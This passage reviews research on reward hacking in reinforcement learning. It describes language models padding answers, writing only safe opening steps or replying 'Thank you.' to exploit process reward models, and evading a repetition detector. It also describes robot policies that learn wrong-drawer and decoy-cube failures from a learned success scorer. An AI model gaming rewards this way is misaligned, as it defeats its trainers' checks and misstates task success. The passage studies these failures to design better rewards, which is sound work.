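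More recent experiments show the same behaviour with other rewards. *ATLAS* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and rewards it for using special tokens that stand for visual operations. Without a penalty for overuse, the model wrote up to 18.7 of these tokens per answer, and its average accuracy fell from 51.3% to 47.0%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that policies often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit, and deducts 0.3 from solutions that loop.

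A reward for length does not always lead to padding. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model earned 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning. It wrote about six on average, and its right answers had more lines than its wrong ones, with a larger share containing arithmetic. It probably helped that a fourth line earned nothing extra.

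### Crediting the worst step

Adding up scores can also reinforce steps in a wrong solution, a fault that Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) try to correct in *Stop Summation*. Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, with the negative score marking an error. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and all later ones, so the first two steps get 1.6 and 0.7, and training makes them more likely even though the solution is wrong. Cheng and colleagues instead give every step up to and including the worst one the worst score, −0.6, and give later steps zero.

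With summed credit, the Qwen model learned to write introductory steps about how to approach a problem, which scored well, and to skip the solution, where it might make mistakes. Training collapsed by step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. With worst-step credit, the model's best saved version averaged 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from rewarding right answers. It also learned in about 30% as many training steps.

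Worst-step credit delayed the exploitation but did not end it. Around step 270, the model began to give empty answers or write things like "Thank you." An answer with one harmless step has no bad step to lower its score, and the process reward model scored each step without information about whether more steps would follow. Cheng and colleagues prevented this by also rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems. That version averaged 53.3, but nearly all of its lead came from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the others scored 60%.

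Training compares each solution with an average of the others, and how that average is computed also affects what the model learns. One method penalized solutions with more steps, so the model put its whole solution into a single very long step, which left no intermediate steps to supervise.

Checking final answers does not fully protect against this either. In a run with doubled process rewards, long, repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check, and the model received many rewards for repeating itself. Training collapsed within five updates. Marking such solutions as wrong helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed. Failures like these help explain why, as Sullivan and Koller note, few developers use learned process reward models for training.

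### When success and failure rise together

The theorem's guarantee depends on the task's own reward, so it doesn't apply when the learned score replaces that reward. Many robotics teams want to make this replacement so that nobody has to write a success test for each task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the reward is replaced.

A simulated robot was trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with only Robometer's estimate of success at the end of each attempt as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward was the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

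A team could easily miss this because success went up and Robometer seemed accurate. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognize.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new frequency of an attempt is proportional to

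(old frequency) × e^(r/β)

where r is its reward and β sets how strongly training holds the policy back. Under light training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. If every attempt had the average score for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The reward model doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer. It only has to prefer it to doing nothing much. By the same rule, if attempts that idle until the time limit score above average, training will produce more idling.

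In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube that had a similar decoy beside it. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position. Training with this bias raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts when the decoy was in that position, and lowered them from 18% to zero when the target was there.

The drawer result carried over to a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, the original policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the Robometer-trained policies 24.2%, and the policies trained on task completion 10.0%.

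This explanation leads to a test that a team can run before training. The team records the initial policy's attempts, labels the wrong-object failures, and checks whether their average score exceeds that of the attempts they would replace. The test was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction in advance. It needs 120 to 512 labeled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run. However, the team can only label a kind of failure it has already thought of.

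Training more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. Changing the images that Robometer scored worked better. After each simulated attempt, a program returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place and rendered the images again for Robometer to score. Opening the upper drawer then earned little reward, because the new images showed it in its starting position. Wrong-drawer failures stayed close to their original level, and success rose as much as with the simulator's own reward. This method requires a simulator in which the program can move objects, so it can't be used to train directly on a real robot.

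### Penalties on time and length

Developers often respond to padding by penalizing each second or token. This can work well when the extra length is unnecessary. Removing the length penalty in *ATLAS* made answers 43.8% longer without making them more accurate.

A flat penalty per token applies to useful work too. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a 200-token check raises the chance of a right answer from 0.85 to 0.90. The check is worth making only if the penalty is below 0.05/200, or 0.00025 per token. On a harder problem, where the same check raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold is 0.0015. A penalty of 0.0005 would teach the model to skip the first check, even though it makes a right answer more likely. *APR* (2026) criticizes such penalties because they cannot distinguish redundant passages from necessary ones.

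*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that instead set a hard limit, cutting off the reward when an answer exceeds a target length. A correct solution slightly over the limit then earns no more than a wrong one, so a model close to the limit is better off guessing.

Other designs try to target the penalty more precisely. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) multiplies the reward for a right answer by a constant below 1 for each further turn, and separately penalizes repeated answers. Another turn that raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the expected reward only if the constant is above about 0.78. The repetition penalty is better targeted than the discount, since repeating a wrong answer rarely helps. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) adjusts its penalty to the complexity of the problem,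 but it detects reflection by keywords, so it penalizes a check that finds an error as much as one that finds nothing.

Robots face the same trade-off with retries. Suppose a second grasp takes 50 steps and works 60% of the time, and success gives a reward of 1. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, trying again yields 0.1 on average. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, it yields −0.4, so a robot that can end the attempt will learn to give up. If dropping the object off the table ends the attempt, the robot may learn to do that. The large failure penalty that Amin and colleagues use guards against this.

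Potential-based rewards can give a policy feedback about length without penalizing length overall. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a prediction of the remaining length as the potential. The reward at each token then indicates whether the model is nearing the end, but a short answer earns no extra reward in total. The predictor should stay fixed during training. Otherwise, the amount added on reaching a state may differ from the amount subtracted on leaving it, and the rewards no longer cancel.

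### How much error each use tolerates

Liang and colleagues argue that the harder a policy optimizes against a reward model, the more faithful to the task the model needs to be. Simple bounds on error propagation support this claim.

A bad progress score does the least harm when it is used only to rank finished attempts, because the team can only select behavior the policy already produces. If 14% of attempts open the wrong drawer and a team keeps the highest-scoring one of every four, at most 45% of the kept attempts will open the wrong drawer, even if those attempts always score highest.

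Weighting or filtering the moments within an attempt requires a more accurate progress score, but scoring errors still do limited damage. If fumbles make up 2% of the frames and a team keeps the highest-scoring 20%, fumbles can make up at most 10% of the frames it keeps. This may be why rough scores were good enough to improve shirt folding. But this limit applies to only one round of filtering. If the team retrains the policy, collects new attempts and filters again, the same error can compound.

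An alarm or a stopping rule acts on individual scores, so errors do not average out. A model that checks a robot once a second and raises a false alarm 1% of the time would interrupt about 95% of five-minute episodes, if its errors were independent. Requiring several bad scores in a row would reduce interruptions but delay the response to a real setback. Liang and colleagues add that recovery depends on whether the robot can still repair the setback, which a measure of current progress does not show.

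A progress score needs to be most accurate when it is used to reward a policy, because no such limit applies. Over thousands of attempts, the policy can make a rare mistake common, as with the decoy cube, or find behaviour that no test set included, such as answering a mathematics problem with "Thank you." Liang and colleagues therefore recommend testing a reward model on selection, rejection of known bad behaviour and small controlled updates before using it for full policy training.
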